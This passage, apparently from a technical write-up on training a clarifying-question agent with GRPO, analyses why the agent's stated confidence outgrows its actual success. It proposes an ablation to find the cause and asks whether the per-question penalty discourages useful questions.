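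That won't fix a separate problem with the last belief, where confidence is 97% but success is 82%, a gap of about twelve standard errors. The designer splits the conversations by what the agent asked. In 40% of them, it asked which report and which Sam the user meant, and it was always right. In the other 60%, it asked only about the report and assumed the user meant Sam Ortiz. That assumption was right 70% of the time, as expected, but the stated confidence rose from 70% at step 200 to 85% at step 400 and 95% at step 600.

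GRPO's division would produce this pattern, but overfitting to the training users could produce a similar one. To tell them apart, the designer restarts from the step 200 checkpoint with the prior fixed and trains two copies, one with the division and one without. If only the copy with the division becomes overconfident, the division is the cause. If both do, the designer can switch to training the belief with a supervised loss and calibrate it on fresh conversations.

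The question rate on clear requests hardly changes, so the agent isn't asking needless questions to collect rewards. If anything, it asks too few. Even the honest agent at step 200 guesses which Sam the user means in 60% of conversations and gets 18% of all requests wrong, and neither repair changes that. Asking "Which Sam?" would raise success in those conversations from 70% to 100%, so the designer should check whether the penalty per question is higher than that improvement is worth.
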